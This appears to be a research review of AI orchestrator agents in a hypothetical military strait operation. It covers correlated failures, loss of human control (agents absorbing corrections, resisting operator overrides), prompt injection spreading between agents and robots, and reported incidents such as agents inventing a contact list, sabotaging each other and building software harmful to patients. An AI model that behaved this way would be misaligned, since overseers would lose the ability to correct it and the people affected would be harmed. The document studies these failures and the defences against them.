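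Using different models may do little to catch an error when the agents share the same evidence. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) simulated three reviewers, two of whom had to approve an action. When all three read the same corrupted evidence, they approved about 97 per cent of unsafe actions, and replacing three copies of one model with three different models made almost no difference. Three copies with separate sources of evidence approved 6.7 per cent. He and Yu chose the simulated reviewers' error rates, so these figures show the effect of sharing evidence, not how often it would mislead real agents. In the strait, three agents that confirm a contact from one drone's video would still provide only one independent confirmation.

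Real models do fail together. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on the same small model, they failed together on 90 per cent of the missions where either failed. Using a different model for one agent weakened the link between their failures, but choosing that model from a different company did not weaken it further.

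Checking can work very well when errors are independent enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk puzzle in more than a million steps by generating at least three answers for each step and taking a vote. However, the puzzle has fixed rules and no opponent who changes the situation or hides information.

### Five ways to fail in the strait

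The commander's order to track every vessel, stay out of the other side's waters and airspace, and avoid a clash could go wrong in at least five ways, even if every drone, boat and transmitter works.

The orchestrator may misinterpret the commander's intent. For example, it might interpret "avoid a clash" as "do not fire" and "track every vessel" as "never lose sight of one", and so have the reconnaissance agent keep a drone within 300 metres of each patrol boat. The drones would do this exactly as instructed, and the boats' crews would think they were about to be attacked. The subordinate agents cannot detect the mistake because they receive only their tasks, not the commander's words. A checker that compares the drones' movements with their tasks would report full compliance.

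*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a "task verification gap", in which someone checks each agent's work against its own task but nobody checks the result against the original request. It cites a test of a three-agent pipeline in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure. Later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

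A constraint can also disappear when the orchestrator splits the work into tasks. Suppose it attaches a ban on entering the other side's territorial waters only to tasks that involve photography. A drone then comes down in the sea, and the supply agent receives the task "recover the drone before dark" without the ban. The recovery boat takes the shortest route, which runs through the other side's waters.

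Long missions make such losses more likely. An agent compresses its records to save memory, and *The Horizon Gap* notes that a method designed to keep whatever helps with the task can drop a limit that has not yet come up. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) uses the term "intent loss" for a series of steps that are each authorised but together defeat the intended purpose. In its example, an agent told to use computing resources efficiently makes many small changes that eventually shut down the backup databases.

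On the fourth day, a storm cuts the orchestrator's link to three drones. The two governments have agreed to withdraw their forces from the middle of the strait at noon. The commander tells the orchestrator, which revises the plan at once, but the three drones keep following the old plan. At five past twelve, the other side sees three drones where it expected none. The orchestrator cannot tell whether a silent drone has crashed, has received the new order but cannot reply, or is still carrying out the old one.

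No software can remove this uncertainty entirely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a classic computer science result that no fixed procedure can guarantee agreement among a group of machines if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one machine may crash. Practical systems assume that messages usually arrive within some time limit, and jamming breaks that assumption. A human crew out of contact would also miss the new order, but it might have heard about the talks and become cautious.

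Two subordinates can also work against each other. In the simplest case, a drone flies into its own side's jamming, but two actions can also look like an attack when they happen together. For example, the jamming agent blinds the coastal radar for ten minutes to hide a drone. Meanwhile, the reconnaissance agent sends two uncrewed boats towards the harbour mouth, just outside territorial waters, to count the ships at anchor. Both tasks are routine and within the standing orders, but from the harbour they look like the start of a raid. The orchestrator had both tasks in its plan, but it was checking routes, fuel and frequencies, not how an opponent would interpret the two actions together.

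The orchestrator may pass on a false report as fact. For example, a reconnaissance agent might describe a tube on a patrol boat's deck as a possible missile launcher, with 55 per cent confidence. The orchestrator, condensing forty reports into one page, writes "patrol boat carries missiles". The strike-options agent then plans for missiles, and the jamming agent adds the boat's radar to its list of radars to jam. The reconnaissance agent reads the same page and labels its next blurred photograph with more confidence. The commander sees several agents agree, although they are all relying on the same doubtful picture.

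Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model contains a small version of this loss. Suppose three team leaders each report the majority view of three workers. Two teams vote yes by two to one, and the third votes no unanimously. The supervisor receives two yes votes and one no, although five of the nine workers voted no. If the leaders report vote counts instead of verdicts, the supervisor can see the overall majority.

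Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in 2025, the AI Village, in which OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although humans repeatedly told them that there was no list. The false belief spread even though the agents came from different companies. It spread through a shared file system, so an orchestrator is only one of several ways a falsehood can spread.

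### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

A tester could examine the jamming agent and the reconnaissance agent separately for a month without seeing the false raid, because the problem arises only when both act in the same ten minutes. This kind of accident is well known to safety engineers. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software registered the jolt of its unfolding legs as touchdown and cut the engines too early, even though the legs and the software each worked as specified. They conclude that safety, unlike reliability, is a property only of the whole system.

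The team's error rate can't be determined from each agent's error rate alone. If four agents each succeed on 75 per cent of missions and every mission needs all four to succeed, the team's success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 75 per cent, depending on how often the agents fail on the same missions.

- If they all fail on the same missions, the team succeeds 75 per cent of the time.
- If their failures are independent, it succeeds about 32 per cent of the time.
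- If each agent fails on a different quarter of the missions, it never succeeds.

Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore measure how agents fail together. In data from a four-stage team, adding these measurements raised the success rate the researchers could guarantee from 25 to 41 per cent. The example also shows that shared faults make a chain succeed more often than multiplying its stages' success rates would predict, because the failures fall on the same missions. But shared faults also make a checker miss more errors.

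Reid and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system over many rounds and introducing faults, such as a missing agent, a late message or two contradictory reports. They admit that this is expensive. Each added agent multiplies the number of possible situations, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and the agents adapt to one another. A military tester would also need a convincing stand-in for the opponent.

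### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* describes two properties that make a system prone to them. The first is complexity, meaning that the parts interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and that operators can observe only indirectly. The second is tight coupling, meaning that steps follow each other quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack. Small failures happen in every system, but in a complex one they can combine in unexpected ways, and tight coupling spreads the result before anyone understands it.

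Four failures coincided at Three Mile Island, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. "The system caused the accident, not the operators," Perrow wrote, as quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019). He called such accidents normal because they follow from a system's structure, even if rare.

The team in the strait is complex in Perrow's sense, because every agent relies on the same shared picture and jamming affects friend and enemy alike. How tightly coupled it is depends on the orchestrator's authority. If the orchestrator only proposes plans, each plan waits for a human, which provides slack. If it gives orders directly to vehicles, most of that slack disappears. Similarity between agents can have a comparable effect. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that bad behaviour spreads faster among agents that are too close and too alike.

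Perrow's theory also raises a dilemma for anyone who builds an orchestrator. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only those at the top can see the whole system, but complex systems need local control, because only people close to an odd failure can make sense of it. Perrow saw no clear way to have both without a massive and inefficient redesign. He found that the designers of risky systems usually centralised control too much, though he granted that a quick central response had advantages.

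A rival school studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including two US aircraft carriers and US air traffic control. It credits their record to agreement that safety matters as much as performance, constant learning from near misses, plenty of backup, and a culture that combines a clear chain of command with local initiative. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. This suggests that a system could answer Perrow's dilemma by having the centre plan the operation and letting anyone stop it.

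Dulac and colleagues criticise both sides. They argue that the organisations in these studies were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to allow time to correct mistakes, and the researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying. Perrow reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces and found the high-reliability theory inadequate. But Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow gave up too early. The only remedy he considered was backup equipment, which adds complexity. Designers can also remove hazards, simplify the system or loosen the coupling.

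This criticism of Perrow is persuasive for orchestrators, because their tight coupling is largely a design choice. A five-minute delay before any jamming order takes effect would do little harm on most days, and it would have given someone a chance to notice the boats near the harbour. The carrier example is harder to copy, because a sailor who aborts a landing can see the deck, while a subordinate agent that knows only its own task, and perhaps runs on the same model as the orchestrator, may find no reason to object.

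### "The Controllability Trap"

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), published in March, is the most detailed attempt to apply such ideas to military agents. Sahoo names six ways in which humans can lose control of these agents and proposes a measure against each. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and the numbers in its worked scenario are illustrative.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Proposed measure |
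| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it, perhaps because an enemy has planted false context | Before deployment, compare the agent's interpretations with the intended meanings, in both honest and manipulated settings |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but hardly changes what it does | Divide the actual change in behaviour by the intended one, and require at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones |
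| Belief resistance | The agent's own evidence outweighs the operator's word | Make the agent report its confidence and sources, flag disagreements, and defer to explicit overrides unless they breach fixed safety limits |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small authorised actions add up to something that nobody can undo | Score each action from 0 to 1 for irreversibility, and pause for approval when the total reaches a set budget |
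| State divergence | The operator's idea of what the agent is doing goes out of date | Require regular summaries, and allow only reversible actions if the operator misses one |
| Cascade severance | One compromised agent behaves oddly, its peers turn defensive and resist correction, and they then look compromised too | Have agents report odd behaviour to the operator instead of reacting to it, and isolate those that stop responding |

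In the strait, the drones that flew too close to the patrol boats are a case of interpretive divergence, and the three that missed the noon agreement are a case of state divergence. Sahoo says that most of the six failures have no counterpart in traditional automation, which is fair if the comparison is with a drone that follows fixed waypoints. But human officers also misread orders and quietly work around corrections, so the list does not by itself show that agents are harder to control than a human staff.

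Sahoo turns each of the six into a score between 0 and 1 and takes the lowest as the overall Control Quality Score, reasoning that control is only as good as its weakest part. Above 0.8 the mission continues normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8 operators watch more closely. Below 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4 they need explicit approval for anything except holding position and protecting themselves. Below 0.2 they go into a preset safe state, such as returning to base. Software outside the agents enforces these limits so that an agent cannot reason its way around them. Operators also occasionally send harmless corrections, disguised as routine commands, to test whether the agents still respond. Sahoo divides responsibility for these measures among developers, procurement agencies, commanders, national regulators and international bodies.

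In the worked scenario, eight drones watch a contested river crossing. Each has an irreversibility budget of 5, the group has a joint budget of 25, and the operator receives a summary every 15 minutes. The score starts at 0.92. At minute 23 an enemy feeds in false sensor data about a valuable target, three drones accept it, and the score falls to 0.64. At minute 28 the commander tells the drones to ignore the target. Two of the three comply, but the third moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score drops to 0.58, and all eight drones are no longer allowed to take irreversible actions. Five minutes later the commander resets the third drone's beliefs about the target, and a check of its sources identifies the false feed. The score rises to 0.71, then to 0.86 by minute 45.

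Sahoo's arithmetic is not quite consistent. At minute 28 he divides the stubborn drone's correction ratio of 0.4 by a target of 0.6, but at the start and after the reset he uses the ratio undivided. If he had also done so at minute 28, the score would be 0.40, on the edge of the next level of restriction. Small choices like this affect what the drones may do, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibrating against real data.

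The score can suffer from the same common-cause failure as any other check. It first fell because the drones and the operator disagreed about the target. If the same false feed had fooled the operator, they would have agreed, and that part of the score would have stayed high. Sahoo also worries about the opposite attack, in which an enemy drives the score down to stop healthy drones from working, and concedes that six dials and a stream of test commands may overload a commander.

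### The case for having a centre

A central agent can also prevent failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that one worker's error can stay local if the orchestrator checks the workers' reports against independent evidence, but becomes global if the orchestrator sends the same false premise to all of them. If the ten subordinates in the earlier example each err 1 per cent of the time, at least one would err in about 9.6 per cent of cases. Adding an orchestrator that catches nine in ten of their errors, but makes a mistake of its own in 1 per cent of cases, would reduce the failure rate to about 2 per cent, but in half of those failures all ten subordinates would be wrong together. That is a good trade-off when the harm is roughly proportional to the number of agents that fail, as it often is in an office, and a worse one when a coordinated mistake could look like an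 attack.

The orchestrator is also the only agent that has access to every task. It could have detected the dangerous combination of a blinded radar and two approaching boats if its designers had instructed it to check for such combinations. The members of a swarm would have had to discover the danger by exchanging messages, and two sections of a human staff might have found out only afterwards. The orchestrator's advantage depends on messages arriving intact. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites fault tests in which teams without a hierarchy coped far better with corrupted messages, because evidence could reach agents by another route.

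A central orchestrator also provides one place to stop the system. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation has authority over all the agents if it owns them all, but loses that full authority once agents from other organisations join. They recommend that an orchestrator pass its shutdown signal on to its subordinates, which can otherwise keep running with nobody in charge. In the storm, however, the three drones that missed the new plan would also have missed the order to stop. Reid and colleagues therefore also suggest a time limit after which each subordinate shuts itself down. For a drone over the strait, shutting down would have to mean flying home by a route that someone had checked in advance.

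## What experiments on teams of AI agents have found

To measure whether a central agent catches errors or passes them on, researchers give the same task to a single agent, a team with an orchestrator and a team without one, and compare the results. Almost all such experiments involve civilian work, such as analysing companies, writing software or booking appointments, and only the security tests include an adversary. But the experiments use real AI models, whose mistakes may not fit the assumptions used in calculations.

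### Parallel and sequential work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the newest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every structure had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so differences in the results should come from the structure.

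The researchers tested a single agent and four kinds of team. In an uncoordinated group, each agent works alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In an orchestrated team, the agents communicate only with the orchestrator, which checks their reports before combining them. In a debating team, which is the closest to a swarm, every agent can talk to every other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets some agents talk directly to each other.

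| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with an uncoordinated group | Change with an orchestrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

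Success in financial analysis rose from 34.9 per cent with a single agent to 63.1 per cent with an orchestrator, while success in Minecraft fell from 56.8 to 28.2 per cent.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while another follows the news about a merger and a third estimates the effect on operations, and none has to wait for the others. Minecraft, a game in which players make objects from raw materials, is harder to divide because each move changes what the next one can be. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, putting the stone in place and crafting the wall. An orchestrated team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory, which everyone could already see, and a third the crafting. Only the crafting was necessary, and messages about the other two subtasks used up computation that the team needed for reasoning. A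 team allowed more computation might have lost less by dividing the task.

The orchestrated team beat the uncoordinated group on five of the six tasks, but its average success rate across all six was 46.3 per cent, compared with 46.6 per cent for the single agent and 47.7 per cent for the debating team. The most statistically robust finding was that a team adds less when a single agent already does well. When the single agent's success rate was above about 45 per cent, adding agents tended to worsen results. Newer models exceed that rate on many tasks of this size, so teams probably now help mainly on longer and broader tasks.

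In the strait, searching several harbours at once resembles the financial task, and combining jamming with drone movements resembles the Minecraft one.

### How much teams amplify errors

Kim and colleagues' two most prominent figures, 17.2 for the uncoordinated group and 4.4 for the orchestrated team, are estimates from the agents' logs of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They do not measure error amplification, which is a team's error rate divided by that of a single agent on the same task. A single agent failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every time would have an error rate only 1.9 times as high.

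Kim and colleagues put the actual ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Dividing the average error rates gives 1.18 for the uncoordinated group and 1.01 for the orchestrated team. By either measure, a team whose orchestrator checks results makes fewer errors than a group in which nobody checks them, but the difference is modest. The log-based figure on its own did not significantly predict team performance.

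### Which agent is at fault

Cemri and colleagues (2025) identified 14 ways in which teams of AI agents fail. Their classification, MAST, sorts these into three groups: faults in the specification or design of the system, misunderstandings between agents, and missing or faulty checks on the result. MAST classifies a fault but doesn't attribute it to a particular agent.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, traced failures in four kinds of orchestrated system, used for research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval. The orchestrator was responsible for most of the failures, and the agents that carried out its tasks were responsible for 32.4 per cent.

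Zhu and colleagues blame the record that piles up in the orchestrator's context as a job goes on. They measured how unsure an orchestrator was about which of seven subordinates to call next, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the orchestrator picks subordinate i. H is zero when the choice is certain and about 2.8 bits when all seven are equally likely. Over time t, they model it as:

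H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The sine term describes the search for the right subordinate, which oscillates and fades as the task gets solved. The logarithmic term describes the growing record, which slowly makes the orchestrator less sure again. H₀ is the constant level of uncertainty. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because the logarithm keeps growing while H cannot exceed 2.8 bits. The runs stopped after 20 steps at most, whereas a week in the strait would take thousands. The researchers also found that models which reason at length do well on isolated tasks but often fail as orchestrators, because the record leaves less room in their context.

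When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on the web-research task, orchestrated teams did better with the strong models as subordinates than with a strong model as orchestrator. This seems to conflict with the finding that orchestrators cause most failures, but both can be true. An orchestrator may cause them because it has the hardest job, and a stronger model may still not do that job much better.

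Orchestrated teams may fail partly because the orchestrator has too little information about its subordinates. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports a telecommunications task that a single agent solved in 34.0 per cent of cases and an orchestrated team in only 12.0 per cent. A single agent that planned and reviewed its own work within one context solved 36.0 per cent, so planning and reviewing did no harm. The team did worse because the work was divided or because the orchestrator could not see the definitions of the tools its subordinates used. In a trial where it could see them, the subordinates carried out about 72 per cent of its orders for changes as issued, up from about 25 per cent.

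These figures come from one small model, but the same problem could plausibly occur at sea. Suppose a transmitter needs four minutes to change frequency and only the jamming agent has this information. The orchestrator would keep issuing plans that the jamming agent has to alter, and the orchestrator's picture of the operation would increasingly differ from what the equipment is doing.

### Diffusion of responsibility

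A problem can also go uncorrected because every agent treats it as someone else's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it in teams of Anthropic's Claude models.

A manager agent divided a programming job among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. They had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget allowed for treating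 only 14.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's, which means it missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. Developers therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing a single agent, or a team on a different task, yet most of the tests they publish are of these kinds. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds almost no evaluations of groups in the safety documents that accompany new models.

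Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams on Mythos Preview did all three less often than a single agent. Averaged over the five models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team did, and differences in these behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of that gap. The link was weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

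Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. The researchers had coders review each other's work, gave each coder a reviewer, and had the manager review everything, then repeated these reviews with instructions to look for safety problems. They required coders to report concerns to the manager. They also told every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system and should fix any safety problem it saw, the closest equivalent to the aircraft-carrier rule that any sailor may abort a landing. None of these measures closed the gap on the sepsis task. A group chat narrowed it for some models.

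Appointing one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the share of cases caught to 26 percentage points above the ordinary team's. A safety document that the manager wrote for everyone alone raised it by 15 points, apparently by making the coders more cautious, since they tested the program no more often than before. The document and the lead together raised it by 32 points. The safety lead ran on the same model as all the other agents, so it had no independent view of the problem and caught more because it had been told to look.

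In another test, teams wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically doubtful clients. Adding an ethics lead who stood outside the normal chain of delegation and had authority over the team raised the Opus 4.1 team's score above the single agent's. The equivalent in the strait would be an agent that doesn't answer to the orchestrator, examines how all the current tasks together look to the other side, and can stop any of them. The evidence for this idea comes from one company's models. It also rests on the assumption that the single agent strikes the right balance between cost and safety, which a hospital or a navy might dispute.

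### Teams with nobody in charge

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone, with teams that have no manager and in which each agent serves a different person. The agents' users want different things, so a bad result does not always mean that agents with a shared goal failed to coordinate. But the agents compete for a limited resource, much as drones compete for radio frequencies and places to recharge.

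In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the value of the best possible plan, while a team whose agents could exchange messages achieved 30 per cent. Many agents in large teams never acted. For GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82 per cent in teams of four to 25 per cent in teams of sixteen.

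Teams of every size did better when they were given a lead that directed the other agents and had no jobs of its own. This lead resembles a military orchestrator more than the coordinator does, because the coordinator does all the work itself. When Paliskara and colleagues told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.

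The teams may have lacked a ranking of priorities more than a leader. In another setting, agents working for four programmers had to merge code before a deadline that not all of them could meet. A team with a leader and a published ranking of priorities reached 97 per cent of the best possible value, but agents on Opus 5 did about as well with the ranking and no leader. A commander's intent can include such a ranking, and a swarm could follow it too.

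### Copies of one model

Agents that run on the same model can also fail together without a shared plan. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents began building a game at the same moment and 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. In another test, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

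This weakens one argument for swarms. Ten drones running copies of one model without an orchestrator might all pick the same gap in the coastal radar at the same minute, and the other side would see a coordinated move even though nobody had planned one. An orchestrator could stagger the drones. Differences in what each drone has seen would make identical choices less likely, as Anthropic expects for agents in ordinary use.

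*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction between language models can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or overturn the models' preferences. These effects do not grow in proportion to the size of the group, so a navy that tests five drones could misjudge how fifty would behave.

Groups of agents can also decide too early, based on what every member already knows. Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time and groups running the other models only 17 to 36 per cent, whereas a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. An orchestrator could act as that single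 agent, but only if its subordinates report details that seem to contradict the rest, such as the man in the water, and not just "small craft deployed".

Naming a leader made little difference when Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game over 12 hours. In some groups, one agent had the title of chief executive and gave the others their assignments. The games were bad in every version.

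Anthropic also ran a test in which three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. An orchestrator would avoid this by assigning compatible tasks, but if it assigned incompatible ones by mistake, its own agents might treat each other as enemies.

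### False reports and hidden instructions

An enemy can try to deceive agents with false information or with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them as orders.

Anthropic tested how agents handle false information by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions about a situation it knew only through reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a set rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle find the liar by comparing them. In a task about choosing routes, Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent accuracy as the lying increased, while the Sonnet models dropped to 62 per cent. Newer models generally did better, which is encouraging for an orchestrator with several drones over the same water, though an orchestrator with only one drone there would have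 no other reports to check against.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested prompt injection on a financial system with an orchestrator and five specialist agents. They tried 14 types of attack, with 50 variants of each, and counted an attack as successful when an agent did something outside its role. They then added four defences: digital signatures to show which agent had sent each message, filters between agents to detect instructions hidden in data, fixed limits that restricted each agent to the tools for its job, and a separate monitor to detect unusual traffic.

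| Route of the attack | Success with ordinary instructions to resist | Success with all four defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's input | 19% | 3.8% |
| Outside material that agents read | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's own coordination | 28% | 3.4% |

Signatures alone cut the success rate of attacks through messages between agents from 31 to 2.8 per cent. They had no effect on attacks that used instructions in outside material, which succeeded 43 per cent of the time. A signature proves that a reconnaissance agent sent a report, but the report can still be wrong if outside material misled the agent.

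Paul and Nandy report that attacks succeeded 31.2 per cent of the time overall before the defences and 4.2 per cent after, although the four rates in the right-hand column imply an average of 3.2 per cent. Neither number is a forecast for a current system, because the models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3) all date from 2024 and the published rates are the worst of the three. But the attacks did not adapt to the defences. Paul and Nandy cite a review of 78 studies in which attackers who did adapt beat leading defences more than 85 per cent of the time.

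Prompt injection can also spread between robots. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested simulated kitchen robots under a central planner, which chose every robot's next action in one request to a language model. When false text reached only the first of two robots, the second acted on it in all five runs. When the text reached only the second robot, the first never acted on it, because the planner handled the robots in a fixed order and had already chosen the first robot's action before it reached the text. With three robots, false text that reached the first affected each of the others in 60 per cent of runs.

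In 13 of the 30 attacked runs with two or three robots, the team carried out at least part of the attacker's goal and also finished its assigned work. A supervisor who checked only whether the work was done would have missed the attack. Making a separate request for each robot reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The experiment shows that text can cross from one robot to another, but with one small model and five runs per condition, it cannot establish how often this would happen.

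Other tests found less spread between agents. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), attempts to make agents in a group chat reveal a secret mostly failed, and when one agent revealed it, the other two did not repeat it. In a system with a root agent and subordinates, a single attempt failed in all five trials, but persistent attempts succeeded in three of five. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026), twenty researchers, some of them trying to cause trouble, interacted with six agents in a live setting for two weeks. The paper reports ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour.

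The orchestrator is the most valuable target for an enemy because its orders reach every subordinate and its summary reaches the commander. Paul and Nandy write that it was a target in eight of their 14 types of attack, though their own list names it in nine. An enemy will seldom be able to write to the orchestrator directly, so the practical way to attack it is through what it reads, such as a subordinate's report, an intercepted document or a drone's camera footage. The system's security may therefore depend more on its weakest sensor than on its best-protected computer. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warns that attackers could use prompt injection to extract valuable information for military purposes, and that links between agents make the cascading and escalatory effects of a cyber incident harder to predict.

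### When a central agent contains errors

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a central agent contains errors or spreads them, and much of the difference comes from the task. A central agent helped when the parts of a task were separate and their results were easy to verify. Kim and colleagues found that single agents left out something already established in 15.8 to 25.2 per cent of cases, compared with 8.3 per cent for orchestrated teams. The contradiction rate was also lower, at 9.1 per cent for orchestrated teams and 12.3 to 18.7 per cent for single agents. This is evidence that a chain of summaries need not lose information, at least when an orchestrator compares several reports on the same subject. Factual errors fell most in financial analysis, where the results are numbers.

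Coordination failures affected 12.4 per cent of cases for the hybrid team, which had an orchestrator and also let agents contact each other directly, compared with 1.8 per cent for the team with only an orchestrator. The additional links between agents did not lead to more checking.

An agent in a central position does not necessarily catch errors. In one of the settings in *Worse Together*, agents placed joint orders for a group, such as a shared meal, and one person had a special request. The request reached the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99 per cent of runs, but it was in that agent's context at the time of ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed runs with Opus 5 and tried two remedies. When only a lead agent could place the order, 47.4 per cent of the reruns succeeded, hardly more than the 45.5 per cent that succeeded on a plain second try.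 When the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73.1 per cent succeeded. The manager's review in the sepsis study may have failed for the same reason, since the manager had authority but did not reliably find out what the finished program would do to patients.

A central agent that can't be trusted is worse than having no central agent. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town of agents from three organisations in which a central host decided which actions the rules allowed. An honest host prevented every crime. When the host's own organisation cheated, the host let through 71 of that organisation's crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints against the organisation's agents, and upheld all 55 false accusations those agents made against others. The other agents kept filing reports and never acted against the cheats. A shared record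 that each organisation verified for itself prevented both the crimes and the false convictions. All the agents ran on Grok models, and the researchers had designed the record system they were testing. An orchestrator under an enemy's influence would be in a similar position, because its subordinates would keep reporting to it and have no other authority to turn to.

In the strait, whether an orchestrator reduces mistakes therefore depends on the decision. It can compare two drones' counts of the ships in a harbour, and it will probably catch more mistakes than it adds. It has no similar way to check the assumption that the other side will see a ten-minute loss of radar as routine. If that assumption is wrong, every task the orchestrator assigns that afternoon will be based on it.

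### What war would change

*Worse Together* tested teams that could not exchange messages, a rough parallel to jamming. On the shared computing budget, teams running on Opus 5 achieved 7 per cent of the best possible value without messages and 30 per cent with them. In a clinic with a crowded calendar, however, teams without messages did at least as well as teams with them for four of five models, because every agent could read the same patient notes. A shared record can replace messages, but drones would need a radio link to reach it. Unlike the teams in the experiment, which never had messages, a jammed team would also lose its link halfway through a plan, at a time the enemy chose, and might not know which orders had arrived.

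Anthropic's results with a lying scout can't be assumed to apply to a military adversary, because the scout lied at a fixed rate and honest scouts covered some of the same ground. A navy that wanted to mislead an orchestrator could tell the truth for six days and lie on the seventh, or show every sensor the same false picture. The success rates of defences against prompt injection have a similar limitation, because they describe a fixed set of attacks.

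Feedback would also be scarce. In the sepsis experiment, a safety lead found the harm because the agents could run their program on patients whose diagnosis was known and count the deaths. No such data exist for how a particular government will interpret two boats near its harbour, and that government might never reveal what it had thought. A safety lead in the strait would have the authority that made the difference in the experiment but couldn't run such a test. Qi and colleagues point out that when one agent's error passes through several others, the original cause becomes hard to find even in an ordinary system. It would be harder still to find after a drone had sunk, because the drone's log would be incomplete.

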